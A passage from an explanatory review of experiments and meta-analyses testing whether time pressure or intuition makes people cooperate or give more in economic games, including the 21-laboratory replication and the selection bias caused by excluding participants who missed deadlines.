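Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found a result consistent with either explanation. Time pressure raised contributions when the researchers described the game to participants as a competition, but not when they used the standard description from Study 6. Rand, a member of the original team, had therefore failed to find the original effect.

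Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015) reanalyzed the 2012 and 2014 data by decision time rather than by experimental group. The great majority of decisions took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. Average cooperation showed no clear trend with decision time, and among the few people who answered in under four seconds, the faster ones seemed to cooperate less. This last finding is a correlation, like Study 1's, and comes from a small, self-selected group, but it removes some of the support that the 2012 correlations had seemed to give.

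### Replications by other teams

In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) reported five experiments on Mechanical Turk, the first designed to extend the finding. If people cooperate out of a habit formed in dealings with other people, a deadline should raise contributions when the teammates are human and make no difference when they are computers that contribute random amounts. The experiment varied whether the teammates were humans or computers, and whether participants knew what their teammates had contributed.

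When no effect appeared, they suspected that their instructions might have prompted everyone to deliberate by spelling out the payoff rule and working through an example. In Experiments 2a, 2b and 2c, they copied the instructions of Study 6 and removed the remaining differences one at a time. Participants typed their contribution in a box in 2a and moved a slider in 2b, as in Study 6. In 2c, participants in the delay group had to keep track of the time themselves. Experiment 3 repeated 2c with people who reported no experience of such games.

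| Experiment | Teammates | Participants | Hurried (cents of 40) | Delayed (cents of 40) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, contributions unknown | 68 | 20.76 | 17.14 | +3.62 |
| 1 | People, contributions known | 79 | 21.00 | 22.10 | −1.10 |
| 1 | Computers, contributions unknown | 73 | 24.07 | 22.26 | +1.81 |
| 1 | Computers, contributions known | 66 | 22.07 | 18.38 | +3.69 |
| 2a | People, contributions unknown | 95 | 23.11 | 23.12 | −0.01 |
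| 2b | People, contributions unknown | 88 | 22.73 | 24.60 | −1.87 |
| 2c | People, contributions unknown | 96 | 24.71 | 22.27 | +2.44 |
| 3 | People, contributions unknown | 74 | 19.39 | 21.73 | −2.34 |

None of the differences was significant, even though Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, like Rand and colleagues, excluded anyone who broke the time limits, which should have made an effect easier to find. Experiment 1 had few people to exclude, since only three missed the deadline and the typical hurried participant answered in under four seconds.

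But these experiments were small. The difference in the first row is 9 percentage points, about the same as in Study 7 with everyone included, and it is a null result only because the sample was 68 people. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester combined all eight comparisons and reported a small, non-significant negative effect, but the means in their tables give a slightly positive one. Weighted by precision, contributions average about 1 cent higher under time pressure, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to 3.2 cents, or −3 to 8 percentage points. That interval includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as 8.6 points.

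If experience had removed the effect, inexperienced people in Experiment 3 should still have contributed more under time pressure. Instead, the hurried ones contributed less. With 74 participants this is weak evidence, but Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also reasonably question the explanation itself. Rand and colleagues had counted anyone who had played even once as experienced, and if a lifetime of rewarded cooperation builds the habit of cooperating, it is hard to see how a single laboratory game could undo it.

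In answering the other questions in Experiment 1, participants gave about 22 cents on average to teams of computers and about 20 to teams of people. Only 10 percent gave the right answer, 50 cents, when asked what each player would earn if all four contributed 10 of their 40 cents. Another 33 percent said 20 cents, which is each player's share of the pot, because they forgot the 30 cents each player had kept. A contribution to a computer's pot benefits no other person, so at least some of what was counted as cooperation in these experiments must be something else, most likely confusion.

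An experiment at the University of Heidelberg avoided several of these difficulties. Lohse's *Smart or Selfish* (2014), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2016, compared 112 students who had 7 seconds to decide with 108 who had no time limit. Because neither group was forced to wait, any difference had to come from the time pressure. Lohse set the limit at one standard deviation below the average decision time in early sessions, and told students about it only just before the decision screen so that they could not settle on an amount while reading the rules. Nobody who had previously taken part in a public goods experiment could join.

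The hurried students contributed slightly less than the others. The median was the same in both groups, but more of the hurried students gave nothing. The evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.097, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if time pressure had no effect). The social heuristics hypothesis predicts the opposite result, especially among inexperienced participants like these.

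Lohse focused mainly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions. Among students with unlimited time, those who got none right contributed 44 percent of their money and those who got all three right contributed 73 percent. The social heuristics hypothesis implies the opposite pattern. When another 64 students shared the pot with a computer program, the average contribution dropped to 26 percent, and the highest scorers were among those least likely to waste money on it, which suggests that high scorers were not simply confused about the rules. Under time pressure, the link between test scores and contributions disappeared. This fits the self-control account better than the social heuristics hypothesis, because reflective people seem to need time to be more generous. But people who do well on such tests also differ from others in many other ways, and Lohse could not assign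 scores at random.

### What a fair reader could have believed by 2016

By this point there was good reason to give up the 15-point figure, because it depended on the exclusions and no other team had found an effect nearly as large. It was still reasonable to believe in a smaller effect. The 15 pooled studies were the largest body of data on the question, they included the team's unsuccessful studies, and their average effect was positive.

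However, one research group had run all 15 studies, and the effect it found had weakened over time. Tinghög and colleagues, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, and Lohse had each looked for the effect independently and not found it. Zero was at least as good an estimate of the effect as three or four percentage points. The self-control account had not been established either, since nobody had shown that a deadline makes people markedly more selfish. Lohse's small difference came closest.

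More experiments of 70 or 200 people were unlikely to change anyone's mind, because each side could interpret an interval 20 points wide as support for its view. A convincing test needed thousands of participants who had not played before and an analysis that was fixed in advance and included people who missed the deadline.

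## What happened when 21 laboratories repeated the experiment?

In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication of Study 7, the laboratory experiment from the 2012 paper, with 3,596 participants at 21 laboratories in 12 countries. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. When the analysis excluded people who broke the time limits, as in the original analysis, the time-pressure group contributed 10.37 points more. Whether the replication supports the original finding therefore depends on which analysis is right.

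### The protocol

Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen, whose own earlier experiments had found no effect, wrote the protocol. David Rand supplied the original materials, advised them throughout and vetted the final version, which makes it hard to argue that the replication failed because sceptics left out something essential. The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* invited laboratories to join in June 2015 and accepted 23, of which 21 collected enough data. Known sceptics, including Tinghög, Lohse, Myrseth and Wollbrant, ran some of the laboratories, and Anthony Evans, who had published with Rand, ran another.

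Each laboratory aimed to test at least 75 students in each condition. Sessions normally had 12 or more people, so that nobody could work out which three others in the room were in their group. The laboratories adjusted the $4 stake to local prices, for example to 80 rupees in India and 65 crowns in the Czech Republic. The protocol also encouraged them to recruit early in the semester, when fewer students would have taken part in similar studies.

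Participants chose their contribution by moving a slider. The original experiment had no on-screen timer, but the replication added one at the suggestion of Rand, who based his advice on his experience with later studies. Even with the timer, 65.9 percent of the hurried participants missed the 10-second deadline, compared with about half in 2012. At the Indian laboratory, only 8 of 88 answered in time. In the delay group, 92.5 percent followed the instructions. Waiting was easier than what the hurried students had to do, which was to understand the question, work an unfamiliar slider and settle on an amount within 10 seconds.

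### The result with everyone included

The preregistered primary analysis was intent-to-treat. It estimated an effect of −0.37 points, about a cent and a half out of $4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. That interval excludes the 8.6-point rise in the original data with everyone included. The original interval is wide enough to contain −0.37, so the two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, but the replication's estimate is almost five times as precise.

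Results from individual laboratories ranged from a fall of 9.36 points in Sweden to a rise of 7.87 in Germany. With about 85 people in each condition, chance alone can produce differences of that size. I², the share of the variation between laboratories that exceeds what chance would produce, was 2.72 percent. There was little variation beyond chance even though the amount people gave differed a great deal between laboratories, with Hungarian students contributing more than 80 percent of their money and Spanish students less than half. If a deadline made people more cooperative in some of these places and not in others, the results should have varied more.

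Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, compared each laboratory's result with the h-index of its senior researcher, a score that combines how many papers someone has published with how often others cite them. Researchers with high scores found no larger an effect than novices. This result doesn't support the idea that less capable researchers failed to bring out a delicate effect, although the h-index is a crude measure of experimental skill.

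Bouwmeester and colleagues also tested two other explanations for a missing effect. Rand's team had argued that experience with such games weakens the habit of cooperating. But among the 2,000 participants who said they had never done anything like this before, hurried people contributed 2.19 points less than delayed people. Confusion could also hide an effect, since people who think contributing is profitable have no reason to stop after reflection. Among the 2,304 participants who understood the payoffs, hurried people contributed 0.64 points less.

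### How excluding people can create an effect

The effect came back only when the analysis left out people who broke the time limits. Leaving them out can create a difference even if time pressure influences nobody, because the hurried group then contains only fast people, while the delay group still contains both fast and slow people. In the invented figures below, the fast half of people give 80 percent of their money and the slow half give 40 percent in both conditions.

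| Condition | Fast half gives | Slow half gives | Average of everyone | Average of those who obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 80% | 40% (too late) | 60% | 80% |
| Forced delay | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *F* be the average contribution of fast people, *S* that of slow people and *q* the share of people who are fast. Those who meet the deadline average *F*, and the delay group averages *qF* + (1 − *q*)*S*. The difference between them is

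(1 − *q*) × (*F* − *S*),

or the share of people who miss the deadline multiplied by the gap between fast and slow. In the example this is 0.5 × 40 = 20.

In the replication, 65.9 percent of the hurried group missed the deadline. The delay group lost the 7.5 percent of its members who answered too early, presumably fast people. Out of every 100 people in the delay group, that leaves 26.6 fast and 65.9 slow, so slow people make up about 71 percent of the remaining 92.5. The false effect is 0.71 × (*F* − *S*), which equals the observed 10.37 points if fast people give only 14.6 points more than slow people.

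The data contain gaps of about this size. Averaged over all the laboratories, hurried participants who met the deadline gave about 69 percent of their money, and those who missed it gave about 56 percent. This gap alone does not prove selection, because it could also appear if the deadline made those who met it more generous. The delay group is more informative. In that group, 134 people answered within 10 seconds despite instructions to wait. They gave about 72 percent, and those who waited gave about 61 percent.

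Nobody had hurried these 134 people, so a deadline cannot explain their generosity. The group is small, and the 11-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points. They may have given more because they acted on intuition, as a supporter of the social heuristics hypothesis could argue, but they would have done so without a deadline. Comparing people like them with everyone else therefore does not show the effect of imposing one.

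### The opposite worry

An intent-to-treat analysis can understate the effect of haste when many people miss the deadline. Two-thirds of the hurried group answered too late, so the null result might mean only that the experimenters failed to hurry enough people.

In the replication, the instructions raised the share of people who answered within 10 seconds from 7.5 to 34.1 percent, a difference of 26.6 points. If answering this fast added 10.37 points to a person's contribution, and the deadline did nothing to those who missed it, average contributions would rise by 0.266 × 10.37, or about 2.8 points. The upper end of the confidence interval is only 1.86 points, so missed deadlines can't easily explain why the effect is large in one analysis and absent in the other.

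The experiments could still have missed a smaller effect. Dividing 1.86 by 0.266 gives 7.0, so the data are compatible with a rise of up to seven points among the people whom the deadline pushed below 10 seconds. This limit is probably too high, because the people who missed the deadline also hurried. In every laboratory except the Indian one, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the delay group took between 22 and 34. If deciding in 14 seconds instead of 28 also makes people a little more cooperative, the deadline affected far more than a quarter of the group, and its effect on each of them must have been smaller.

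Protzko and Schooler made a formal correction of this kind with an instrumental-variable analysis, which allows for disobedience without excluding anyone. They estimated that people who decided quickly contributed 1.378 percent more, with an interval from −2.76 to 5.517. The positive sign is doubtful, because dividing the replication's −0.37 by 0.266 gives about −1.4. Protzko and Schooler coded participants by whether each had obeyed, and fewer people obeyed under time pressure, which may have reversed the sign. With either sign, the estimate is small and not statistically significant.

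Bouwmeester and colleagues give another argument for selection. If the deadline made those who met it about 10 points more generous, and the average did not change, it must have made the latecomers about 5 points less generous. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, deliberating makes people less generous. The 10-second deadline would therefore have to make the latecomers deliberate more than the people the experimenters had asked to think carefully. Bouwmeester and colleagues accept that this is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and selection explains the pattern without it.

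### Rand's reply

Rand responded in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, a commentary published with the report. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand was glad that the result for compliant participants alone resembled the original, but conceded that the null result with everyone included "does raise important questions about the existence of a causal effect". Rand considered the data ambiguous, because either a true effect or selection could have produced them, and offered further analyses in favour of a true effect.

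Rand argued that people who miss the deadline have not really received the treatment. If the instruction failed to make them rely on intuition, including them blurs the comparison between intuition and deliberation. Excluding them does not bias the comparison as long as they resemble the people who remain, and Rand argued that they did, because observable characteristics did not predict who obeyed the time limits.

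The point about failed treatment is sound, but it justifies correcting for dilution, as above, not excluding the latecomers. The claim that the two kinds of people are alike is weaker, because a later re-analysis of the 15 experiments that Rand's team pooled in 2014 showed that those who obeyed were a selected group.

Even a perfect match on everything the researchers recorded would not have been enough, because they could not observe how inclined each person was to give before the clock started. Someone who wants to give everything can push the slider to the end at once, while someone torn between two amounts takes longer. Rand had acknowledged the danger in 2014, when he and Cone wrote that excluding people who broke the time limit "can impair causal inference".

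The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, described the replication as "partially successful". That is generous, because the analysis that succeeded cannot separate the effect of a deadline from differences between people. Rand is right that the 10.37-point figure alone could reflect either. Given the overall result, it is much more likely to reflect differences between people, though the deadline could still have had a modest effect.

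### Later experiments in which most people obeyed

If nearly everyone in an experiment meets the time limits, both analyses give almost the same answer and the dispute does not arise. Bouwmeester and colleagues recommended that researchers look for a procedure that achieves this or use something other than time limits. Compliance was still a problem in a later experiment in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, where only 26 percent of hurried participants answered in time.

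In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer got most participants to obey the time limits. They recruited 935 British residents online, few of whom had played a public goods game before. Each person had 40 pence to keep or contribute. Participants first practised with the slider, then learned that anyone who broke the time limit would earn nothing from the task. Under time pressure, 90.0 percent answered within 10 seconds, and 92.7 percent of the delay group waited as long as required. The average decision took 6.9 seconds under time pressure and 32.9 seconds in the delay group.

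Isler, Maule and Starmer also compared three sets of instructions. One was the short text from Study 6 in the 2012 paper. Another was a longer text that added the formulas and numerical examples economists usually provide. The third let participants try out contributions on an on-screen calculator. The researchers expected time pressure to raise contributions with the short text and the calculator, but not with the longer text, because its analytical style might make everyone deliberate.

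| Instructions | Participants | Time pressure minus delay, everyone included | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 314 | +7.44 points | −0.22 to 15.10 |
| Long text | 308 | −0.49 points | −7.93 to 6.95 |
| Calculator | 313 | +4.75 points | −2.81 to 12.32 |

The interval for the short text just includes zero, but the researchers counted the result as significant because their test compared the ranking of contributions instead of their averages (p = 0.025). Excluding the few who disobeyed lowered the estimate only slightly, to 7.12 points. Combining the short text and the calculator gave a rise of 6.09 points (interval 0.70 to 11.48). Isler, Maule and Starmer described this as the first evidence of intuitive cooperation under time pressure from a team unconnected with the original one.

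The finding is fair evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis, since selection cannot explain it, but it depends on leaving out the long text. Averaged over all three sets of instructions, the rise is about 3.9 points, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to 8.3, which includes zero. Leaving out the long text follows the researchers' prediction, but their data do not establish that the instructions matter, because the short and long texts differ by 7.9 points with a margin of error of almost 11. The long text also did not help people understand the game. Only 32 percent of those who read it knew both which contribution would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most, compared with 43 percent for the short text and 51 percent for the calculator.

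The same three researchers, with Simon Gächter, later ran two larger, preregistered experiments that again paid people only if they kept to the time limits. These are the experiments by Isler and colleagues that compared the standard game with one in which players could withdraw money from a full pot. In the first, 93.6 percent of the hurried participants met a 10-second deadline. Across 1,384 people with time limits, hurried participants contributed 6.31 of their 10 tokens on average and delayed participants 6.43, a difference that chance could easily explain.

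In the second experiment, with 1,597 people and a five-second deadline, time pressure lowered contributions by 3 percentage points overall. All of that decrease came from the version with withdrawals. In the standard game, average contributions were almost identical in the two conditions. That comparison included nearly 800 people and had a margin of error of only about four or five points, so it should have detected an effect as large as the one from 2018.

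One result did favour the social heuristics hypothesis. In the standard game, only 0.8 percent of people contributed nothing when they had five seconds to decide, compared with 4.8 percent of those who had to wait. This is weak evidence that reflection creates more free riders (people who keep their own money and share in what the others give), because Isler and colleagues had not planned the comparison and the first experiment showed no such pattern (3.1 percent under time pressure and 2.0 percent under delay).

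Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) ran preregistered repeats of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including Study 8 of the 2012 paper, which used a writing task instead of a deadline to induce intuition or deliberation. With several times as many participants as the original, they found no significant effect on contributions. This result weakens the general case for intuitive cooperation, but it is not direct evidence about time pressure.

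The clearest positive result comes from Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues, in *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* (2017). In this preregistered experiment, 1,140 Americans on Mechanical Turk played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers first taught them the rules and required them to fill in the payoffs for an example correctly before continuing. In a pilot study, people typically needed 17 seconds to choose, so the team set the limit at 15 seconds instead of 10, and only nine people missed it.

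Everett and colleagues also excluded the same kind of person from the time-pressure and delay groups. After their main decision, people in the delay group played an extra round under time pressure, and the researchers excluded the nine who were too slow in that round. A third group had no time limit.

Under time pressure, 63 percent cooperated, compared with 57 percent without a limit and 49 percent under forced delay. The 14-point difference between pressure and delay has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group without a limit cooperated 6 points less than the pressure group and 8 points more than the delay group, and neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level. These results give little support to Everett and colleagues' conclusion that the delay had a larger effect than the deadline, by making people deliberate.

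This experiment differed from the standard test in ways that may matter. The researchers told participants that they belonged to one of two rival teams and that their partner was from the same team or the other one. They described the payoffs to half of the participants as gains and to the other half as losses from an initial bonus. When the partner was from the other team and the payoffs were described as losses, 62 percent cooperated under time pressure and 35 percent under delay. When the partner was a teammate and the payoffs were described as gains, the condition most like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, 69 percent cooperated under time pressure and 62 percent under delay, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

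Everett and colleagues say their sample was too small to show whether the effect really differed between these conditions. But the larger gap under rivalry fits Cone and Rand's finding that time pressure raised contributions only when they described the game as a competition.

Everett and colleagues also acknowledge that they deceived participants, who were all on the same team and received the same 70-cent bonus whatever they chose. The deception matters more if participants doubted the instructions, as experienced Mechanical Turk workers may have. Of those who opened the study, 22 percent left before the game, most of them during the instructions and training. They left at similar rates in each condition, which probably rules out dropout as the cause of the effect, but the remaining sample is less typical. Repeating the experiment with real payments and no mention of teams would show whether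 deciding quickly makes people cooperate in general or mainly when they have a rival in mind.

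## What do all the cooperation and giving experiments show together?

Across all the cooperation experiments, people pushed towards intuition cooperate two or three percentage points more than people pushed towards deliberation. Much of that difference comes from six experiments in which researchers asked participants to follow their emotions. Without those six, the difference is between one and two points, and analysts disagree about whether it is real. The experiments on giving show almost no average effect.

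### Pure and strategic cooperation

David Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, covered 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Rand separated pure cooperation, where helping costs a player money whatever anyone else does, from strategic cooperation, where helping may turn out to be the most profitable choice. The trust game involves both. A sender gives money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Sending money is strategic because the sender may profit if the receiver is fair. The receiver always earns more by returning nothing, so returning money is pure cooperation.

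Across 51 studies of pure cooperation, promoting intuition raised cooperation by 6.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.4 to 8.9. (Rand's abstract gives the rise as 17.3 percent, relative to a starting level of about 35 percent.) In 16 studies of strategic cooperation, the difference was −0.4 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 2.1. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the contrast, which the social heuristics hypothesis predicts.

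The 6.1-point figure is less reliable because Rand left out participants who had disobeyed their instructions. With everyone included, the rise was about 4.2 points. In the time-pressure experiments, which Capraro counts as 27 of the 51, the rise was 4.3 points among those who obeyed but only 1.3 with everyone included. The 1.3 is the better figure, because the later replication by 21 laboratories showed how much such exclusions can distort a comparison. So even in an analysis by the theory's main proponent, deadlines had made little difference on average, and the larger overall figure came from experiments that used other methods.

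### Adding the replications

Kvarven and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, analysed 82 experiments with 29,087 people, counting each of the 21 laboratories separately. The team included the sceptics Tinghög, Myrseth and Wollbrant. They kept all participants in the analysis, whether or not they had followed the instructions. Their main analysis used only one-shot games in which players choose at the same time, which ruled out trust games.

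Kvarven and colleagues also kept experiments that announced the deadline in the instructions, most of them by Tinghög's team. Rand had dropped these because the announcement might interfere with people's understanding of the game. Kvarven's team thought that deadlines carry this risk whenever participants learn of them, and pointed out that Tinghög's team had at least got people to answer in time.

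They found that promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points (p = 0.005), about half of Rand's 2016 estimate with everyone included. But the results varied widely (I² = 62 percent), from a fall of 9 points in one experiment to a rise of 32 in another. They estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about five points, which would put most of them between −8 and 12, so the average describes them poorly.

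To find out where the variation came from, they compared the methods. Their estimates work out as follows.

| Method of promoting intuition | Effect on cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Emotion induction | +15.5 |
| Recall induction | +1.8 |
| Other induction | +3.2 |
| Cognitive load | +1.3 |
| Time pressure | +0.6 |
| Ego depletion | +0.4 |

Only emotion induction had an effect reliably different from that of time pressure, and the estimated effect of time pressure was indistinguishable from zero. When Kvarven and colleagues removed the six emotion-induction experiments, which made up 7 percent of the data, the overall effect fell to 1 point (p = 0.076) and I² fell to about 20 percent.

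The drop in I² matters as much as the drop in the average. Defenders of intuitive cooperation had often described the effect as real, but strong in some settings and absent in others. When the emotion-induction studies are excluded, the remaining results cluster near zero and vary little more than would be expected by chance.

Individuals could still differ a lot, because studies with a similar mix of people would have similar averages. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, reports that highly prosocial people are quick to cooperate and highly individualist people are quick to defect. But this is a correlation between speed and choice, so it doesn't show how a deadline would affect either group.

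Kvarven and colleagues also pooled only the preregistered studies, which were the 21-laboratory replication, the repeat by Camerer's team of the 2012 writing task, and Everett's prisoner's dilemma. The effect was 0.79 points and not significant. Even this may be slightly too high, because it includes the 14-point difference that Everett's team found in an experiment that deceived its participants. Kvarven and colleagues had set out to exclude studies that used deception.

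### Rand's update

Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, responded to an early version of that work with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments on pure cooperation, this time without excluding any participants. Cooperation was 3.1 points higher under intuition, or 1.6 points higher when experiments that induced emotion were left out (p = 0.009).

| Analysis | Experiments | Participants counted | All methods | Without emotion induction |
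|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand's 2016 analysis | 51 | Only those who obeyed | +6.1 | – |
| Rand's 2016 analysis | 51 | Everyone | +4.2 | – |
| Rand (2019) | 91 | Everyone | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Kvarven and colleagues (2020) | 82 | Everyone | +2.2 | +1.0 |

Rand concluded that the evidence supports the social heuristics hypothesis, while Kvarven and colleagues concluded that it doesn't. But without the emotion-induction studies, their estimates differ by only 0.6 points, and each lies inside the other's confidence interval (0.4 to 2.8 for Rand, roughly −0.1 to 2.1 for Kvarven and colleagues).

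Part of the remaining gap comes from two field experiments that Rand included, which varied how long people had to decide whether to return a lost glove to its owner. Kvarven and colleagues left them out because the owner has no chance to reciprocate, which they think makes returning the glove altruism and not cooperation. Rand answered that it fits the definition of pure cooperation, as do the trust game and other games in which players move in turn. Rand's reading of the definition is defensible. But when Kvarven and colleagues put the turn-taking games back and left the glove experiments out, the effect stayed small and non-significant, at no more than 1.8 points in any version. If statistical significance depends on whether returning a glove counts as cooperation, it is weak evidence for the effect.

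Rand also argued that many experiments find no effect because participants miss the deadline or misunderstand the game, and that better designs would reveal larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues tested the deadline explanation by comparing each study's effect with the share of participants who followed instructions. Studies with higher compliance did not have reliably larger effects, either across all methods or among the time-pressure studies alone. The studies differ in many other ways, so noncompliance could still have weakened the measured effects somewhat, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

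### Telling people to follow their emotions

The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether experiments that induce emotion belong in the analysis. In one such experiment, reported in *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation*, Levine, Barasch and colleagues (2018) had 692 people play a prisoner's dilemma and told them to rely on either emotion or reason. Each participant made two choices, one for a partner who had decided emotionally and one for a partner who had decided rationally. With an emotional partner, 57.0 percent of the emotion group cooperated, compared with 31.5 percent of the reason group. With a rational partner, the figures were 46.9 and 33.2 percent.

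These differences of 25.5 and 13.7 points are much larger than the average effect of a deadline. But most people already think of those who decide by emotion as kind. In another experiment by Levine and colleagues, 364 people guessed whether an earlier player had cooperated, with a chance to win $75 if they were right. Of those told that the player had decided "based on emotion", 60.7 percent guessed that the player had cooperated, compared with 23.2 percent of those told that the player had decided "based on reason".

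A participant could therefore easily take an instruction to use emotion as a request to be nice, and an instruction to use reason as a request to work out what pays. Psychologists call it a demand effect when people do what they believe the experimenter wants. The 692 players had an especially strong cue, because before each choice they predicted whether their emotional or rational partner had cooperated, and the researchers then reminded them which way to decide themselves.

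A deadline is much less likely to make participants think that the experimenter expects generosity, though they may guess that the study is about speed. In the guessing experiment, people who thought the player had relied more on emotion were more likely to predict cooperation (a correlation of 0.37). The correlation was weaker for how intuitively the player seemed to have decided (0.23) and close to zero for how quickly (−0.01).

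There is still a case for keeping the emotion-induction experiments. Players in the emotion condition had money at stake, and many kept it despite any hint in the instruction. The instruction also seems to have changed how people decided. The emotion group averaged 4.44 on a seven-point scale of reliance on emotion, compared with 2.51 for the reason group. Perhaps emotion induction works because it is the only method strong enough to change how people think. Kvarven and colleagues consider this possible but less plausible than a demand effect.

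Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *Affect and prosocial behavior*, asked a diverse sample of 1,828 Swedes to decide with either the "heart" or the "brain" in a series of games with real money. According to Capraro, the appeal to emotion again made people more prosocial, so the effect is not limited to online workers in America.

In an earlier working paper, *Inducing Cooperation with Emotion*, Gärtner, Tinghög and Västfjäll (2020) found that emotion induction raised cooperation among people who usually rely on reason, but not among people who usually rely on emotion. This favours keeping the method, because emotional people who are told to be emotional have nothing to change, whereas a hint to be nice ought to affect both kinds of people. But when participants could decide in their usual way, the emotional ones cooperated no more than the rational ones. This counts against the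 defence, because if deciding emotionally makes people cooperate, those who do it habitually should have cooperated more.

Emotion induction probably does change what people do. But Kvarven and colleagues are right to treat it separately, because the social heuristics hypothesis did not predict that an appeal to emotion would work where deadlines, memory tasks and tiredness fail. We learn little about fast thinking from an average that combines emotion induction with the other methods.

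### How many participants a small effect needs

An effect of one or two percentage points is very hard to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Kvarven and colleagues assumed that contributions have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when many people give everything or nothing.

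Suppose researchers split *N* people equally between two conditions. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is then 2 × 40 ÷ √*N*. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *N* gives

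*N* = (2.8 × 2 × 40 ÷ effect)² = (224 ÷ effect)².

Detecting an effect of 1.8 points, the largest that Kvarven and colleagues found in any of their checks without emotion induction, takes about 15,500 people. Detecting a 1-point effect takes about 50,000. In a prisoner's dilemma where half the players cooperate, the standard deviation is 50, so detecting a 1-point effect takes 78,400 people.

By the same formula, even the replication with 3,596 participants had 80 percent power only for effects of about 3.7 points or more. An experiment with 200 people needs a true effect of nearly 16 points to have the same power. Its measured difference has to exceed 11 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 1.8 points, any significant increase will overstate it at least sixfold. This helps explain how some experiments could report large effects and many others find no significant effect, while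 the underlying effect hardly changed.

### Giving money away

The results for giving are simpler. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments from 22 studies, with 12,574 people in 12 countries. About two-thirds used some form of dictator game and the rest used donations to charity. The average effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation), was −0.015, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. If gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, as in some of the dictator games, that is a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 1.0.

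None of the methods had a significant effect, with estimates ranging from −0.034 for time pressure to 0.021 for cognitive load. This is equally a problem for the self-control account, which predicts a clear fall in generosity, and for the view that people are generous by instinct.

Thirteen of the 60 experiments produced a significant effect, with less giving under intuition in eight and more in five. Fromell and colleagues think these results are most likely false positives. But chance alone would produce only about three significant results in 60, so either researchers reported their results selectively or some of the differences are real. Fromell and colleagues also found that the effect did not depend on the amount of money, the country, the type of participant, the method, or whether the recipient was a charity.

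The effect of intuition may depend on who has the money at the start. In eight experiments the recipient had it, and the participant decided how much to take. Promoting intuition seemed to favour recipients more in these games than in ordinary ones, by almost a third of a standard deviation, but the difference was significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. People who think less may leave the money where it is, which would look generous in these games but selfish when they start with the money themselves.

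Fromell and colleagues also ran an experiment that would work even if some people are selfish by instinct and others generous. They reasoned that for both kinds of people, choosing between their own gain and someone else's should set intuition against deliberation, and overriding the impulse should use up self-control. They had 99 students make 16 choices in which the option that paid them more always paid the recipient less. Another 99 made 16 choices in which the same option was best for both. Both groups then spent five minutes on the Stroop task.

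The students who had faced the conflicts rated their choices as harder but did only slightly worse on the task, averaging 146 correct answers compared with 149. Chance could explain the gap (p = 0.157). The test was weak, since Fromell and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference this small would take about 450 deciders in each group. It also relies on ego depletion, which is disputed.

### Is giving intuitive for women?

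Rand and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the average hides a difference between women and men. They cited research showing that people like, hire and promote women less when the women don't seem unselfish enough, as evidence that daily life rewards altruism more in women. In 22 dictator-game experiments with 4,366 people, promoting intuition raised women's giving by 3.8 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 5.7). Men's giving fell by 2.0 points, which was not quite significant. The effect differed between the sexes by 5.5 points (interval 2.6 to 8.5).

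Rand and colleagues were careful to keep participants who broke the time limits and to include 13 unpublished experiments of their own, among them failed pilots. They also looked for the mechanism in three of the experiments, with 1,831 people, and found that deliberation reduced giving more strongly among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms, such as "dominant" or "independent". But those three experiments were among the 22, so they don't provide an independent test of the claim about women.

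Fromell and colleagues provided one. They had separate results for women and men in 50 experiments with 10,728 people, including 18 of the original 22. They had dropped the other four because of deception. The estimates below are in Cohen's *d*, and a positive figure means more giving under intuition.

| Experiments | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18 from the original analysis | +0.135 | −0.078 |
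| 32 added later | −0.070 | −0.066 |
| All 50 | −0.008 | −0.079 |

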